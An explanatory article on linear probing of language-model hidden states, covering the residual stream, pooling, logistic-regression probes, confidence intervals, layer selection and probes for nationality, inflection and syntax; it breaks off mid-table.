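# Linear probing of transformer hidden states for nationality and other sociolinguistic attributes

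## Hidden states, linear probes and what a probe result means

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the numbers inside a neural network, while the network stays fixed. Researchers studying language models at first probed mostly for grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. They have since probed for social properties, including the age or gender of the user and the nationality of the character that a prompt tells the model to play.

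Suppose a prompt asks a model to write the introduction to a research article as a Chinese postdoctoral researcher, and the model produces 200 words of ordinary academic English. Could someone who had only the model's internal numbers for those words tell that the assigned author was Chinese and not British? Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) tested this in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, using Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Their probe separated the two nationalities almost perfectly, but it is harder to determine what that result shows about the model.

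A persona is the identity that a prompt assigns to the model. It is separate from the user's identity, so someone in Leeds can ask for a Chinese persona. Jackson and colleagues treat nationality as a sociolinguistic attribute, meaning a social property of a speaker or writer associated with how they use language. Dialect, age and gender are other examples. The association is statistical. Someone who writes "lift" for "elevator" is more likely to be British, but many who do so are not.

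### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in terms that much later work on model internals also uses.

The model first swaps each token for a list of numbers, its embedding. The list then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention combines information from different tokens; the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's numbers separately. Both parts add their output to the numbers already there. So if e is a token's embedding, and a and m are the outputs of attention and the MLP, the token's vector after layer k is

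h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₖ + mₖ)

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding turns the sum into a score for every possible next token.

A hidden state is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer. ("Activations" is a looser word for any of a network's internal numbers.) In Gemma 3 4B, a hidden state has 2,560 numbers. Jackson and colleagues saved one hidden state for each generated token at each of 35 layers, so a text of 300 tokens, their upper limit, yields 10,500 hidden states.

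Reading the numbers in a hidden state one at a time would be of little use. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged axes, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. Any information a hidden state holds about nationality is therefore likely to lie in a combination of many numbers, and the probe is trained to find that combination.

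### How a prompt reaches the words that follow it

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For the token at position i, a head does the following:

1. It multiplies the vector x of every available token by a matrix, which gives a value vector for each: vⱼ = W_V xⱼ.
2. It computes a weight Aᵢⱼ for each of those tokens, large where token j matches what position i calls for. The weights add up to one.
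3. It takes the weighted sum of the values, rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
4. It multiplies that sum by another matrix and adds the result, W_O rᵢ, to the residual stream at position i.

A model that generates text from left to right can attend to the current token and every token before it, including the prompt. When Gemma is halfway through its introduction, attention heads in every layer can still attend to the word "Chinese" in the instructions and add some of the information at that position to the current hidden state. The hidden state for a neutral word like "assessment" can therefore contain some information about the assigned nationality.

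*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) used activation patching to trace this path in persona prompts. The method copies activations from one run of a model into another, here between runs with different identities, and measures how much the answer changes. The results led to the hypothesis that early MLP layers build up persona information at the tokens that name the identity, and that later attention layers retrieve it. Of eight attention heads with a strong effect on the output, five consistently placed more attention on tokens for racial identities.

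The same mechanism works over whole conversations. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied dialogues in which a user hints at their race, gender or age, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration, and then asks for film recommendations. They measured only at the last token of the final request, reasoning that it "already integrates every preceding turn".

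Jackson and colleagues kept only the vectors of generated tokens, but attention can still carry information from the prompt into those vectors. In the Chinese postdoc example, a probe might be detecting a trace of the word "Chinese", a richer pattern for how such an author writes, or the words generated so far, since each becomes input for the next. A high score is compatible with all three.

### What a probe is

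*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the standard critical survey of the method, describes two models. The original model turns an input into hidden states, and a separate classifier predicts a property z from those states. Researchers train the classifier on labelled examples without changing the original model.

For a property with two values, a linear probe is one line of arithmetic:

score = w · h + b

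Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the products and adds b to get a score. A positive score might mean "Chinese" and a negative one "British". The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe divides that space in two with a flat boundary at right angles to w. If the probe predicts well on texts it was not trained on, the property is decodable.

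Belinkov traces probing to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings to recover grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016), working on image recognition, introduced the word "probe" for a linear classifier at an intermediate layer in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and made sure that the measurements never influenced the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block measured, with almost no increases along the way.

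That result is possible because a probe measures how accessible a property is, and accessibility can improve with depth even as the amount of information shrinks. A network computes each layer from the one before, so a later layer cannot contain more information about the input image than an earlier one. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between information and accessibility with a photograph of a lion and the same image as a dump of raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information as the photograph, but only the photograph would help a person on the savannah.

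In a transformer, the limit on information applies to all the token vectors together, but the vector at a single position can gain information with depth because attention brings it in from other positions. When a nationality probe does better at a middle layer than at the first, the model may have made information already at that position easier for the probe to use, or attention may have added more from elsewhere in the prompt.

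The linear probe has barely changed in ten years. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, still uses a linear probe as one of its baselines for newer designs, averaging the probe's scores over all the tokens of a text.

### Why the probe is usually linear

One reason to use a linear probe is that a more powerful probe may learn the task itself. A large neural network given only word embeddings and enough parsed sentences may learn to parse, and its success would then be weak evidence about the model that supplied the embeddings. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so more of the credit for a good score belongs to the hidden states. Belinkov reports that Hewitt and Liang tested this by giving probes arbitrary labels that they could only memorise. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the arbitrary ones,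 while the gap was small for non-linear probes.

Even a linear probe can overfit. With 2,560 weights and a couple of hundred training texts, it can usually fit any labelling of those texts, so only its scores on unseen texts count.

Pimentel and colleagues, also discussed in Belinkov's survey, argue instead that measuring how much information a representation has about a property requires the most powerful probe available. They are right about that question, but it is a strange one to ask of a hidden state, since the input always has at least as much information as anything computed from it. Researchers running probing studies mostly want to know what information the model has made easy to extract, and a weak probe is better for measuring that.

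The other reason is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In word embeddings, for example, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false, because some transformers place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. Many examples support the weak version, including sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, and political leaning, but it is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it.

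Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity can be tested only if it specifies a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs. "Language models represent nationality linearly" is too vague to be true or false. A testable version would be that a linear probe separates British from Chinese personas at a particular layer of Gemma 3 4B, over a particular set of prompts.

A hidden state of 2,560 numbers can represent far more than 2,560 features, because a space of that size has room for vastly more than 2,560 directions if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout has to be able to recover each one.

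Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that the direction in which a feature shifts the hidden state and the direction a probe uses to detect that feature are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. For example, suppose hidden states have just two numbers, a change of persona from British to Chinese adds (1, 0), and a change of topic adds some multiple of (1, 1). A probe that ignores topic needs weights such as (1, −1), because the topic's contribution then cancels to zero while the persona's comes to 1. A researcher who added these weights to the hidden state to make the persona "more Chinese" would move it along (1, −1) instead of the persona's own direction, (1, 0).

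### Decodable, computed, used

When people say that a model "encodes" or "represents" nationality, they may mean that a probe can predict it, that the model has inferred something that was not plain from the text, or that the model's output depends on it. Each claim needs its own evidence.

**Decodable** is the weakest claim. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with 94 to 98% accuracy. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on short word sequences from the same conversations, without a language model, and it reached 92 to 98%. The attributes are certainly decodable, but the conversations were role-plays written to make the user reveal the attribute, so the probe scores cannot show whether the model formed any representation of the user.

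To show that a model has **computed** an attribute, a probe must recover more than the surface of the input supplies. A clear example is a transformer trained only on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to one's own colour, so knowing the board requires tracking the flips. Garg built a baseline that knows who placed each disc but ignores flips, and it gets about 80% of squares right. A linear probe for black, white or empty scores 74%, below the baseline, so it gives no evidence that the model tracks the board. When the squares are relabelled as "mine", "theirs" or empty from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe reaches 99% against a baseline of 81%. The record of placements cannot account for that gap, so the model must be computing the effect of the flips. The example also shows that a probe's result can depend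 heavily on the choice of labels.

For language, the usual comparison is a text-only baseline, a classifier that works from words or character sequences alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information internal to the model only if it beats both such a classifier and always guessing the most common label. With personas, the meaning of this comparison depends on which text the baseline is given. The prompt names the nationality, so a classifier given the prompt would never be wrong. A baseline given only the generated introduction is a fair test of whether the hidden states hold more than the visible prose does, but a probe could beat it just by detecting a copy of the nationality word from the prompt.

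To say that a model **used** an attribute is to claim that the attribute affected its output. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers removed a grammatical property from a model's hidden states and found that a high probe score did not reliably predict a large loss in the model's performance. Evidence of use therefore requires changing the hidden states and observing the output. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) did this in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, using a direction for race that they had found by probing. The direction affected the models' answers to at least one question, which country a user's parents came from. Pushing the activations further along it moved the guesses from Nigeria towards France, and pushing them the opposite way reversed the shift.

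A model can use a property without having computed it in the sense above. When Gemma is told to write as a Chinese postdoc, it doesn't need to infer the nationality, but the instruction may still shape every sentence. Testing this would require altering the nationality signal during generation and checking whether the introduction changes. Jackson and colleagues did not run this test, and they say their probe shows that nationality is recoverable, which leaves open whether it affects the prose.

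## Building a linear probe at every layer

A researcher might have Gemma 3 4B write 250 research introductions, half under a British persona and half under a Chinese one, then train a probe at each layer on 200 of them and hold out the other 50. Fitting the probes takes little time. It is harder to decide which hidden states to use and how far to trust the probes' scores.

### Saving the activations

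The researcher runs each text through the model once, without changing its weights, and saves the hidden states at every layer. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) did this for speech recordings with Gemma 4 12B. The model has 48 layers, but they got 49 vectors per token because they counted the embedding as layer 0.

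Saving hidden states at every layer takes a lot of disk space. A 300-token text in Gemma 3 4B yields 300 × 35 × 2,560 numbers, about 27 million, or 54 megabytes at two bytes each. 250 such texts take roughly 13 gigabytes. Averaging over the tokens before saving cuts each text to 89,600 numbers, but makes it impossible to examine single words later. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) saved only every fifth layer of a 70-billion-parameter model.

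Researchers must also decide whether to keep the prompt in context when they record hidden states. Jackson and colleagues recorded them while the model was writing, so the attention heads had access to the persona instruction throughout. The alternative is to feed the finished introduction back to the model on its own. The attention heads then have no access to the word "Chinese" in the instructions, so anything the probe finds must come from the prose, but these are no longer the hidden states that produced the text. Rahul and colleagues left out even an instruction as neutral as "Listen to this audio", because attention could mix it into every hidden state that followed.

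### Choosing which tokens to read

The probe needs one vector per text, and the model supplies one per token. Turning many vectors into one is called pooling.

The simplest option is to keep the last token, since attention can carry information from every earlier token to that position. Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, where they probed whether a document answers a search query. Their last token came just before the model's own verdict, so it was a natural place to find the evidence. But the last token of a finished introduction is usually a full stop, and predicting what comes next may not require the author's nationality.

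Jackson and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all generated tokens. This works well for a faint signal spread through the whole text, because the quirks of individual words tend to cancel, but it dilutes a signal concentrated in a few tokens. If only 5 tokens in 200 carry information about nationality, the mean shrinks their contribution to a fortieth. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each coordinate, preserves large values from a few tokens, but the resulting vector doesn't match any single token's hidden state.

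EleutherAI, an AI research group, compared probes on two collections of datasets using small Gemma models. Mean pooling generally did better on the first collection, and last-token probes did better on the second. The pooling method is therefore another setting to tune on the training texts.

A researcher can also skip pooling and train the probe on single tokens, as Jackson and colleagues did in a second analysis. Each token then gets its own score, which shows where in a text the signal is strongest. Tokens from the same text share a label and a topic, so 200 texts of 200 tokens are not 40,000 independent examples, and all the tokens of a text have to stay on the same side of the train-test split.

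### What an inserted sentence adds

Some researchers append their own text to the input and train probes on the hidden state of its last token. To probe for attributes of a chatbot's users, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, appended "I think the [attribute] of this user is" to each conversation as the start of the chatbot's reply. These probes reached the accuracies of 94 to 98% mentioned earlier, compared with 91 to 96% for probes on the last token of the user's own message, with nothing appended.

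The sentence helps because the next word should be a value of the attribute, so the model has to combine whatever clues the conversation contains to predict it. But the model might not have inferred the attribute without the sentence. A probe at that position therefore measures what the model can infer when prompted, and doesn't show that the model had inferred the attribute while answering an ordinary request.

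Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a simpler property, the spelling of words, in *Character Information in Language Models*. They ran 16 models on sentences that only mention a word and on prompts that ask about it. For word length, a probe on the word's own tokens in the neutral sentence scored a negligible 0.003 above a baseline that used only which letters the word contains. At the end of a prompt that asked for the length after three solved examples, the probe scored 0.383 above that baseline. Length therefore became decodable when the prompt asked for it. The experiment does not establish whether the model computed the length there or only put it in a form that a linear probe can use.

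The word's own tokens carried a signal about its first and last letters, and asking the question strengthened that signal. For the last letter, the gain from asking grew with model size, as it did for all four prompt-sensitive tasks. So if a nationality probe with an inserted sentence does better on a 70-billion-parameter model than on a 4-billion-parameter one, part of the difference may be that the larger model is better at answering the implied question.

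Prompts do not always have this effect. *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (2025) compared relevant prompts with random ones on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and only BERT's probes improved significantly. These models are small and old, so the result is consistent with the effect growing with model size. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, however, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that a task-specific prompt improved probes considerably, especially when training data was scarce.

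An inserted sentence is reasonable for studying what a model could infer about someone. Even then, the researcher should also probe a position where the model has not been prompted for the attribute, and report both scores. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) reused Chen and colleagues' sentence but gave their probes an extra class for introductions that disclosed nothing, so the probes did not have to assign every user to a group.

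The inserted sentence also allows a quick check for bugs. Its last word is the same in every text, and models such as Gemma and Llama don't add position information to the embedding. At layer 0 the probe therefore gets identical vectors for British and Chinese texts, so any score above chance means the code has a bug.

### Fitting the probe

Before fitting, most researchers standardise each coordinate of the hidden state:

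z = (h − μ) / s

Here μ is the coordinate's mean over the training texts and s is its standard deviation. Without this step, a coordinate with large values could strongly affect the score with only a small weight, and so incur little of the penalty described below. Including held-out texts when computing either statistic would leak information about them into the probe. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti instead divided each hidden state by its own root-mean-square size, which requires no statistics from other texts.

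Logistic regression then turns the linear score into a probability:

p = σ(w · z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A score of zero gives a probability of one half, and large positive or negative scores give probabilities near one or zero. Training looks for the w and b that make the following quantity as small as possible, which is the form used in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026):

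L(w, b) = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

- N is the number of training texts, here 200, and i runs over them.
- yᵢ is the label of text i: 1 for Chinese, 0 for British.
- pᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to "Chinese" for text i.
- w is the list of 2,560 weights and b the constant.
- ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and α sets how heavily they count.

The first part is the loss for each text, which is the negative natural log of the probability the probe gave to the true label. The loss is 0.05 for a probability of 0.95, 0.69 for an even guess, and 3.0 for a confident mistake that leaves only 0.05 on the true label. The second part is the L2 penalty, which stops the weights from growing without limit. Once a probe separates the training texts perfectly, doubling all its weights makes every probability more extreme and lowers the loss again.

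Jackson and colleagues used the Python library scikit-learn, which sets the strength of the penalty through C, where α = 1/(2CN). With C = 1.0 and 216 training texts, α is about 0.0023. They kept C fixed, which is simple and uses no data for tuning. Bernardelle and colleagues tried 13 strengths from 0.0001 to 100 at every layer and kept whichever did best on validation data. Tuning makes the comparison fairer when some layers need a stronger or weaker penalty, but it requires enough labelled texts to tune on.

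### Alternatives to logistic regression

The difference-of-means probe needs no training. The researcher averages the hidden states of the Chinese texts, subtracts the average of the British ones, and uses the result as the direction w. This takes little compute, so the probe can be run at every layer, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it this way to choose a layer. The direction can also be more stable when there is little data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted directions on two separate halves of 100 prompts. The two difference-of-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical, while two directions from a penalised regression reached only 0.29. Both methods classified the unseen half about equally well.

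The difference of means ignores how the hidden states vary for other reasons. In the two-number example from the previous section, it comes out close to the persona's own direction, (1, 0), if topics are balanced. That makes it the better choice for steering, but its score still changes with the topic. Logistic regression can learn something closer to (1, −1), which cancels the topic. Ying and colleagues compared these two methods and a third linear method on detecting false statements, and chose logistic regression on averaged tokens because it generalized best across domains.

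A small neural network can find curved boundaries, but with 100 hidden units on 2,560 inputs it has more than 256,000 weights to fit, so a good score is weaker evidence about the hidden states. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried one on OLMo2-1B, the weakest of their four models, and it did not significantly improve on the linear probe. There seems to be little reason to use one for demographic attributes.

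The attention-pooled probe learns which tokens to read. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, give its score in a form equivalent to this:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

The vector q determines how much weight aₜ each token t receives, and v plays the role of w. If q is zero, all tokens count equally and the probe is a linear probe on the mean. EleutherAI found that versions with eight sets of weights mostly beat mean pooling on the first of its two collections, while results with a single set were mixed. The weights can also help reveal what a probe relies on. On a dataset of short biographies, the probe gave most weight to gendered words, and it would be similarly easy to spot a nationality probe that focused on "Beijing". With 200 texts, though, the extra parameters increase the risk of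 overfitting, so the mean is the safer starting point.

### Why training accuracy says nothing

If three points on a sheet of paper don't all lie on one line, a straight line can separate the red points from the blue ones however they are coloured. Likewise, a flat boundary in d dimensions can separate any two-colour labelling of d + 1 points, barring coincidences such as three points in a line.

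The example has 200 points in 2,560 dimensions. To fit them perfectly, it is enough to find w and b such that

w · zᵢ + b = +1 for each Chinese text and −1 for each British one.

Fitting the probe to 200 texts gives 200 equations with 2,561 unknowns, one for each value the probe can adjust. Unless some of the hidden states are exact combinations of others, a solution exists for any assignment of +1 and −1 labels, so training accuracy can reach 100% even if the labels are random. Even with more data, for points in general position, the chance that a linear probe can separate randomly labelled texts doesn't fall to one half until there are about 5,100 texts, twice the number of unknowns.

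Such a probe can still work on new texts, partly because hidden states do not spread evenly through the space. Ying and colleagues found that their data had an effective dimensionality below 100 in a space of 8,192 dimensions. The penalty favours small weights, which can separate the classes only along directions in which the texts differ a lot. A property that strongly affects the hidden states will line up with those directions, but labels assigned by coin toss rarely will.

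### What a perfect held-out score is worth

If the probe classifies all 50 held-out texts correctly, its true accuracy, meaning the share it would get right over an unlimited number of similar texts, could still be below 100%. The textbook margin of error misses this uncertainty because it is based on √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed accuracy and n is the number of texts, and this is zero when p is 1.

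*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes an exact alternative for small test sets, the Clopper–Pearson interval. For a perfect score the calculation is short. If the true accuracy is θ, the chance of 50 correct answers in a row is θ⁵⁰. The lower end of the 95% interval is the value at which that chance drops to 2.5%:

θ⁵⁰ = 0.025, so θ = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.929

Jackson and colleagues report 54 correct out of 54, which gives a 95% confidence interval for accuracy with a lower limit of 0.934. A probe that errs on about one text in fifteen could therefore still get a perfect score on this test.

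This assumes that the 50 texts are independent, and texts made from a shared template are not. Suppose they came from 10 templates with five texts each. If the probe tends to get all the texts of a template right or wrong together, the test contains fewer than 50 separate pieces of evidence. A standard approximation is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of texts per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ρ = 0.5 the 50 texts are worth about 17, and the lower bound falls to 0.80. With ρ = 1 they are worth 10, and it falls to 0.69. A perfect score also makes ρ impossible to estimate from the test itself, because there are no errors to compare. (Templates that appear in both training and test texts cause a separate problem, which grouped splits address.)

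Small tests are just as weak at showing that a property is absent. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) use the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen Chinese text scores higher than a randomly chosen British one. A probe that has learned nothing has an average AUC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of √((n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12n₁n₂)) for test groups of n₁ and n₂ texts. With 25 texts in each group, the standard deviation is 0.08, so even an AUC of 0.65 could be due to chance. Hai and Li argue that researchers should call such a result underpowered rather than conclude that the attribute is absent from the model.

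### Choosing the layer

The researcher now has about 35 probes, one per layer, and will want to report the best. If they choose it by its score on the 50 held-out texts, that score tends to overstate how well the probe would do on new texts, because the layer may have scored highest partly by chance.

The effect can be large in a small test. Suppose every layer's probe has a true accuracy of 0.95. The chance that a given layer gets all 50 texts right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the layers' errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 35 layers got all 50 right would be 94%. If nationality were not decodable at all, the best of 35 independent layers would score about 65% on average. Real layers are far from independent, since each hidden state is the previous one plus a small addition, so the true inflation is smaller, by an amount that depends on the data.

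Several teams have measured how much choosing a layer on the test data inflates the score, by comparing the best test score at any layer with the test score at a layer chosen beforehand. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) reports an average gap of 0.034 for models of brain recordings, with one as large as 0.191. In Acharya and colleagues' language models, with 800 examples per task and 12 layers to choose from, the gap was between 0.001 and 0.019. For Gemma 3 4B, Bernardelle and colleagues saw agreement with human judges rise from 0.331 to 0.343 on one task when they used the test data to choose the layer. The inflation is often minor in language models, but it can only make results look better, and it is easy to avoid.

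Cross-validation lets the researcher choose a layer without using the test texts. The researcher divides the 200 training texts into five folds of 40. At each layer, they train a probe on four folds and score it on the fifth, repeat this for each fold, and average the five accuracies. They choose the layer with the highest average, refit its probe on all 200 texts, and score it once on the 50 held-out texts. They report this final accuracy because the cross-validation average, chosen as the highest of 35, is slightly too high. Rahul and colleagues add that the folds must be the same at every layer. Otherwise, two layers' accuracies may differ only because their probes were trained on different texts.

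When there are too few texts to set any aside, nested cross-validation can replace the held-out set. Each fold serves as the test set in turn, and the layer and penalty are chosen using only the remaining folds. Another option is to combine layers instead of choosing one. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) trains a linear probe on almost every layer and then fits a logistic regression to the probes' scores. This may classify better, but it doesn't show where in the network the property is easiest to decode.

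### Reading a curve with a flat top

Plotting accuracy against depth often shows a rise followed by a long plateau. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, a typical example, a probe used the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B to predict whether the model would ask for clarification, and its accuracy stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. Which layer in that range scores highest means little, because with 200 training texts, a lead of half a percentage point is a single text.

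Rahul and colleagues report two figures that show how sharply a probe's score peaks. The first is the earliest layer whose score is within one standard error of the peak, where the standard error is the standard deviation across the five folds divided by √5. If the peak is 0.96 and the standard deviation is 0.03, the standard error is 0.013, and any layer scoring above about 0.947 is treated as equally good. The second is the unbroken range of layers around the peak that reach at least 95% of its score. In their speech data, the score for the speaker's gender peaked at layer 8, but the range ran from layer 1 to layer 33, so "peaks at layer 8" would have been a misleading summary. The score for individual speech sounds peaked at layer 11 with a range of only 8 to 11, so "peaks around layer 10" is fair.

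With mean pooling, layer 0 is an average of word embeddings, so it reflects which words a text contains but not their order. If the nationality probe already scores 0.90 at layer 0 and peaks at 0.96, most of the information it uses is in the vocabulary. If it starts near 0.5 and climbs to 0.96, the later layers make information available that the average embedding does not, whether that information comes from the prose or from the prompt.

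## What probes have recovered about word forms, syntax and meaning

Linguists already had rules for labelling tense, phrase structure and reference, so grammar was a convenient subject for developing probes. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early benchmark of ten classification tasks on English sentences. Two tasks cover surface properties, such as the number of words. Three cover syntax, such as the depth of the parse tree. The other five cover meaning in a loose sense, such as the tense of the main verb or whether an implausible word has replaced one of the originals.

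Conneau and colleagues tested older networks that encoded a whole sentence as one vector. Their results are now mostly of historical interest, but their precautions against shortcuts are still useful. They sampled sentences so that length and parse-tree depth were uncorrelated, since long sentences tend to have deep trees. In the tense task, no target verb appeared in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that "lied" is a past form.

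A text-only classifier working from single words got 77.7% on tense, where chance is 50%. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so the classifier could use the other verbs to guess the answer. The task of detecting a replaced word was much harder to solve by shortcut, because the new word formed pairs with its neighbours that were about as common as the original pairs. The same classifier scored 38% on that task, below chance, while human judges scored 81.2%.

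### Word forms

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) trained two sets of probes at every layer of 25 models. One set predicted a word's lexeme, which is the dictionary word it belongs to ("walk" for "walked"). The other predicted its inflection, such as past tense or plural. A model could represent "walked" as similar to "walk" because they share a meaning, or to "jumped" because they share a tense.

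The models ranged from BERT, a 2018 Google model whose attention runs both forwards and backwards, to decoder models with up to 8 billion parameters. Decoders, which include Gemma and Llama, process text from left to right. The labels came from the English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish texts in Universal Dependencies, a collection that linguists have annotated for grammar under shared guidelines.

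For the linear probe, Li and Subramani used ridge regression, which has a solution in one step:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Each row of X is the hidden state of one training word. The matching row of Y has a 1 in the column of the correct label and 0 everywhere else. I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the L2 penalty. Multiplying a new word's hidden state by W gives a score for every label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction.

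These are the English accuracies for four of the models, from the bottom of the network (0%) to the top (100%):

| Model | Property | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Inflection | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| BERT-Base | Lexeme | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Inflection | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Lexeme | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
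| Llama 3 8B | Inflection | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3 8B | Lexeme | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Inflection | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Lexeme | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Probes can decode inflection at every layer. Accuracy is nearly as high in the bottom layers as in the middle, and later layers add only a few points, because the form of an English word usually shows its inflection. The lexeme becomes harder to recover with depth, with accuracy falling steeply in BERT and more gently and unevenly in the decoders. The largest drop was in Turkish, where average lexeme accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25.

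Li and Subramani suggest that models keep information about inflection because it constrains which words can come next, but retain less about the identity of the current word as context accumulates. They also note that the lexeme task may be harder, because there are far more lexemes than inflections and most errors fall on rare lexemes. The lexeme scores are also weaker evidence than the inflection scores, because probes trained on arbitrary labels for the same words usually came within 0.2 of the lexeme scores but trailed the inflection scores by 0.4 to 0.6 at most depths.

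Li and Subramani then tried steering, which means adding a direction to a hidden state to change the result. For example, to push "jumped" towards an "-ing" form, they added the difference between the two classes' means and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. In most models it changed 98 to 100% of the time at every layer. The exception was DeBERTa-v3-Large, a relative of BERT, where steering suddenly became less effective about three-quarters of the way up the layers. A probe at that depth still identified inflection with 96% accuracy, so a high probe score does not guarantee that steering will work at the same layer.

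The paper's abstract links weak steering to models whose middle layers compress sharply, meaning that a few directions account for nearly all the variation. The detailed results do not fit this well. GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia compress sharply but remained easy to steer, while DeBERTa compresses gradually. The steering test is also narrow. Li and Subramani measured the effect on the probe but did not test whether any of these models would then write "jumping".

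### Syntax as distance

Labels on single words don't show how the words connect. "The chef who went to the store was out of food" contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef, not the store, is out of food. A dependency parse tree records this by linking each word to the word it depends on, so "chef" is linked directly to "was" and "store" is not. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for whole dependency trees in hidden states.

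The structural probe represents the tree as distances between words, where the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In the chef sentence, according to Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "chef" is 1 link from "was" and "store" is 4 links away. Joining every pair of words at distance 1 redraws the tree, so the probe only has to recover the distances.

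A shorter sentence can be worked by hand: "The chef who fell laughed". Its tree has four links: laughed–chef, chef–the, chef–fell and fell–who. Suppose a model's hidden states have just five numbers:

| Word | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| the | (1, 1, 0, 0, 9) |
| chef | (1, 0, 0, 0, 3) |
| who | (1, 0, 1, 1, 7) |
| fell | (1, 0, 1, 0, 4) |
| laughed | (0, 0, 0, 0, 2) |

The fifth number tracks something unrelated to syntax, such as how common the word is, and it distorts the raw distances. The squared distance from "the" to "chef" is 1 + 36 = 37, while from "the" to "who" it is only 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 7, even though "the" belongs to "chef".

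The probe is a matrix B that maps each hidden state to a new vector before measuring:

distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here the right B keeps the first four numbers and drops the fifth. For "chef" and "laughed", the difference is then (1, 0, 0, 0), with a squared length of 1. For "fell" and "laughed" it is (1, 0, 1, 0), with a squared length of 2, even though these two words are next to each other in the sentence. The full set of distances matches the tree exactly:

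| | the | chef | who | fell | laughed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
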